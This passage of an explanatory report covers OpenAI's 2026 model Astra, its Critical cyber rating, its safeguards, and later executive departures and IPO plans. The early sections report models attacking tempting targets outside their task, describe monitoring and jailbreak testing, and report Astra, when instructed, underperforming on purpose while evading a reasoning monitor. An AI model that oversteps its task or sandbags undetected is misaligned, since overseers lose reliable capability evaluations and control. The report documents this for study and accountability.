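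Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own experiments. There is little reason to think the company exaggerated, since a higher rating meant more cost and delay.

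OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It rated Astra High for biological and chemical risks and below High for AI self-improvement.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but it does not appear to have done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still only promised a revision.

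After the break-ins, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. From 7 August it paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and it delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August. Other work on Astra continued under the stricter controls.

Whether this counted as the required halt depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI can argue that the new controls were the missing standard and that it stopped whatever did not meet them. But it was writing that standard while already developing the model that needed it. The critique of the framework had already noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

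Automated monitors now check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools inside OpenAI. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to break the combined safeguards and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the summer break-ins, with tempting targets near an extremely hard task. Astra never went after the targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without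 its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests.

A result in the system card also weakens the first step of the process. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

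Capability tests can support a low rating only if the model performs as well as it can. The result therefore makes Astra's lower ratings less certain, including the one for self-improvement. It does not affect the Critical rating for cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working attack. In Astra's favour, researchers had instructed it to cheat, and in other tests it violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

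OpenAI says only that an internal Safeguards Report informed the last steps, which were the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the protections were sufficient. It names no individuals in that account and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Altman or someone he designated must have approved the launch, but it is unclear whether the committee reviewed it beforehand.

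Product decisions are visible mostly in the launch conditions. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first, with a programme for vetted defenders to follow. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review it and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Brockman, who by then ran both products and sales, had to accept this friction or persuade Altman to reduce it.

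### The autumn dispute and outside auditors

In November, a headline in The Information, *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, pointed to a conflict over safety under Brockman. An obvious source of tension is that the cybersecurity business he wants to expand would sell the ability that OpenAI rates as Astra's most dangerous. Selling it to defenders could make software safer, but every additional customer is another account that an attacker might steal. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change in who approves releases as a result of the dispute.

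On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* under which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. Outside assessors can make up for some of the independence that the safety teams lost in July, as long as OpenAI lets them publish results it dislikes.

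The White House said on 3 December that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so OpenAI may have to choose an auditor before it knows what the auditor will check. It will also have to decide whether the teams under Glaese count as the required safety team or whether it needs a new one.

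### What changed because Simo left

Simo's exit caused very little of this. Altman handed over the safety teams before she went on leave, and OpenAI had been disbanding and merging such teams since 2024. Heidecke's departure became public a day after hers, but WIRED connected it to the safety reorganisation. If Simo had still been at work, Chen's argument about faster releases would have applied just as well, and Astra would have gone through the same steps, with Altman or his designee making the final decision.

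Her exit did change who argues for a launch. Brockman now runs products and sales as well as the data centres and probably security, so if a security problem threatens to delay a product, he has to weigh both sides himself before Altman hears about it. That could make him more willing to accept a delay, because he understands the technical reasons for it, or more inclined to put the launch first. The pauses before Astra's release suggest he is more willing to delay, but they came just after an embarrassing security failure, when almost any executive would have been cautious.

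The risk would be greater if Altman designated Brockman to make final release decisions, as the framework allows, because Brockman would then be judging his own commercial case for release. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Simo's absence may matter more for the everyday harms that the framework does not cover. She had been the senior executive who spoke publicly about teenagers' safety and users' mental health, and Vallone, who led the research on mental health, had already left. Alexander took over responsibility for the consumer products in May, under Brockman, but public accounts do not show who has the final say when a protection against these harms would make ChatGPT less popular.

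## What her exit meant for the planned share listing

When Simo resigned, OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, but had not set a date. On 8 June 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not made a final decision on timing.

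A confidential filing commits a company to very little. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, but the public does not see it unless the company goes ahead with the listing. The company must then publish the filing, called an S-1, at least 15 days before its executives start the roadshow, a series of meetings where they pitch the shares to investors. OpenAI does not appear to have published its S-1 yet.

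### From 2026 to 2027

Altman told staff that week that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026). Three weeks later, on 29 June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company was considering a delay and that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *OpenAI’s Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO*.

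The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* lists other reasons advisers had for recommending a delay. Technology shares were volatile, and shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had done badly since its IPO. OpenAI was making heavy losses, and ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13% on the news. At that point, OpenAI still officially expected Simo to return.

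Friar told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By mid-September Altman had ruled out 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* describes early talks about raising more money privately. Investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026).

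OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). The company had secured $11 billion by early November, according to one source cited by Reuters in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

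The latest article, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026), reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. The company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a funding round that is still open.

*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the postponement to Anthropic's recent Nasdaq listing, the largest in history. That can explain at most the latest adjustment, since by September Altman had already ruled out going public in 2026.

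### Key-person risk

Key-person risk is the harm a company may suffer if a particular leader becomes unavailable. It is greatest when only that person can do certain important work and a successor would need a long time to learn it.

The risk matters more than usual in an IPO like OpenAI's, because buyers would be paying mostly for profits that don't exist yet. Kitson reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Investors judging that forecast will want to know who has to meet it and whether those people are likely to stay.

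An S-1 has to describe the company's executives, their pay and the main risks to the business. Simo still held her post when OpenAI submitted its draft in June, so the draft presumably named her and has needed revising since. The final version also can't describe the loss of senior leaders as only a possibility, because US courts have let investors sue over risk warnings that presented something as hypothetical when it had already happened.

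The S-1 might reveal what OpenAI paid Simo. Under the usual rules, a large company listing in 2027 must itemise 2026 pay for its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executives. It must also include up to two people who would have made the list if they had not left their posts before the end of the year. Simo could well be one of them, although the SEC has been reviewing its pay rules and may change them.

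Simo's experience taking Instacart public was useful to OpenAI. But Friar was chief financial officer of the payments company Square when it listed in 2015, and a finance chief normally does more of the work on an IPO than a head of product. OpenAI also released its superapp and increased its sales while Simo was away. At least in the short run, it could manage without her by relying more on Brockman.

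### Too many departures, or good timing?

A lawyer told The Verge that departures before an IPO are common but that so many at once are not. 智东西 had said the same in July, before Lightcap, Dresser and Malone left. Parekh agreed in August that it was unusual for so many people to leave at once, though he considered the changes themselves routine before a listing.

TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that some investors were worried by then, and includes Simo's exit among the causes. Friar and Brockman planned a private briefing in mid-August to reassure investors about the reshuffle. The article also relays the view that Dresser's exit was an important warning sign, especially because she may have given up substantial compensation by leaving within a year. That view depends on her having chosen to leave, and OpenAI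 most likely removed her.

OpenAI explained that it was streamlining the organisation before the IPO, according to 凤凰网. If an executive is going to leave or be replaced, it is fairer to investors to do it before they buy shares, so they can judge the people who will actually run the company. A company that loses its head of sales two months after listing has to announce the loss to shareholders who paid for a different team.

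These views are compatible. A company should settle its leadership before it lists, but new leaders need time to show what they can do, and replacing many people at once leaves few with a record in their current jobs. The delay helps OpenAI by giving its new leaders more time. If it lists in June 2027, Brockman will have run its products for 14 months, but Rajic, the new head of sales, will have been there for less than a year.

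A wish to settle the leadership early does little to explain Simo's exit, because nobody chose when her health would get worse. Weiss Ratings sensibly advises investors to look at who left rather than how many people did. Her exit was one of the most important by that measure, since she had led most of the company.

### What listed companies must report

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. Item 5.02 of the form covers changes of directors and senior executives. It applies when any of these officers resigns, retires or loses the post:

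- the principal executive officer, president, principal financial officer, principal accounting officer or principal operating officer
- anyone who performs similar functions
- any "named executive officer", meaning one of the executives whose pay the company had to itemise in its most recent disclosure

When an executive resigns, the company has four business days to file, starting when she notifies it of her decision, even orally. Discussing a possible resignation does not start the period.

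SEC staff guidance also covers temporary absences. If a finance chief hands the job to someone else for a time, the company must report that the chief has stepped down temporarily, name the replacement, and file again if the chief returns. The guidance mentions only finance chiefs, but the same reasoning should apply to the other posts on the list. The staff also treat an officer as terminated if the company removes so many duties that the officer no longer does the job, even if the officer keeps the same title.

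When an executive leaves, the company must report the departure and its date on the form, but not the reason. No SEC rule specifically requires a company to disclose an executive's diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. But securities fraud law prohibits misleading statements, including half-truths. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company has said misleading. So a company can usually decline to discuss an executive's illness, but it can't tell investors it expects her back when it knows she isn't returning.

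Apple's handling of Steve Jobs's illness in 2009 shows how much a company may leave out about an executive's health. In January, Jobs, then chief executive, attributed his weight loss to a hormone imbalance. Nine days later he announced a medical leave until the end of June, saying his health problems were more complex than he had thought. Investors learned from The Wall Street Journal in June that he had received a liver transplant. The SEC never brought a case over Apple's disclosures.

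### If OpenAI had been listed

The table applies Item 5.02 to the main events as if OpenAI had been a listed company for several years, with a financial year ending in December. It assumes each event happened on the day staff heard about it.

| Date | Event | Filing required? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Lightcap stops being chief operating officer | Yes | Thursday 9 April |
| 3 April | Simo goes on leave and Brockman covers for her on product | Probably | Thursday 9 April |
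| 15 May | Brockman's control of product becomes permanent | Arguable | Thursday 21 May |
| 9 July | Simo gives up her post | Almost certainly | Wednesday 15 July |

The rule clearly covers Lightcap, as principal operating officer. Whether it also covers Simo depends on how OpenAI classified her. She ran most of the company's operations and Lightcap reported to her, so she arguably performed similar functions. She might not yet have been a named executive officer in early April, because companies have until the end of that month to publish the previous year's pay. OpenAI's latest pay figures could still have been for 2024, when she was only a director. But it would have had to report Lightcap's move by 9 April anyway, and leaving Simo out of that filing would have been hard to justify.

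May is the difficult case because Simo lost control of product strategy but kept her title and, formally, a large business organisation. If OpenAI had taken away so much that she no longer had the same job, it would have had to report a termination, even while saying it expected her back. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the change went that far. A cautious company would have filed, since investors would want to know who was permanently in charge of ChatGPT.

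By July the figures for 2025 would have been public. Executives often receive a large share award when they join, and the whole award counts as pay in the year the company grants it, so Simo would probably have been among the highest paid. The deadline could also have been earlier than 15 July. If she had told OpenAI of her decision on Monday 6 July, for example, the company would have had to file by Friday 10 July.

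That filing would have given her departure date, which is still unclear, and probably the day she notified OpenAI. The company would also have had to summarise any significant new pay arrangement with a named executive officer. That would probably have covered her work as an adviser, whose terms are also still unclear.

OpenAI had none of these duties because it was a private company. Submitting a draft S-1 did not change that, since the duties begin only when the SEC declares the final registration effective. The anti-fraud law did apply, because it also protects people who buy shares privately. The public learned about the events from a leaked memo, a statement to Wired and Simo's own post on X. Simo said far more about her health than the SEC would have required. A listed company would have had to disclose more than OpenAI did about the timing and terms of her exit.

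### No effect that anyone can isolate

Simo's resignation did not start the delay to the listing, because OpenAI was considering it at least ten days before she resigned and the reported reasons were unrelated to her absence. One reason was the stalled growth of ChatGPT, which had been her responsibility, but that concerns her results in the job rather than the effect of her leaving.

OpenAI's valuation rose after she left, and the company is now seeking $1.25 trillion, nearly 50% more than the March figure. Annualised revenue also rose, from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, according to 凤凰网. Kitson reports that OpenAI said annualised revenue grew 70% in the third quarter, the first after her exit, though critics have called its annualised figures ambiguous. These increases don't show that her departure helped, because new models and demand for AI could have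 produced the same growth, or more, if she had stayed.

OpenAI has no public share price that could have reacted on 9 July. Even if it had one, the effect of her exit would have been hard to separate from that of other news at about the same time. 智东西 recounts that the company released the superapp and GPT-5.6, its head of safety left, and Apple sued it, alleging that it stole trade secrets.

Simo's exit could still have reduced OpenAI's valuation by billions of dollars. One per cent of $1.25 trillion is $12.5 billion, but a loss of that size would be impossible to pick out because OpenAI has lowered its target valuation by at least $150 billion since September. Kitson relays investors' complaints about matters including the valuation, non-binding spending commitments, and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, but none about management turnover. The August reports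 of worried investors remain the only direct link between Simo's exit and the listing, and those investors were reacting to the whole series of departures.
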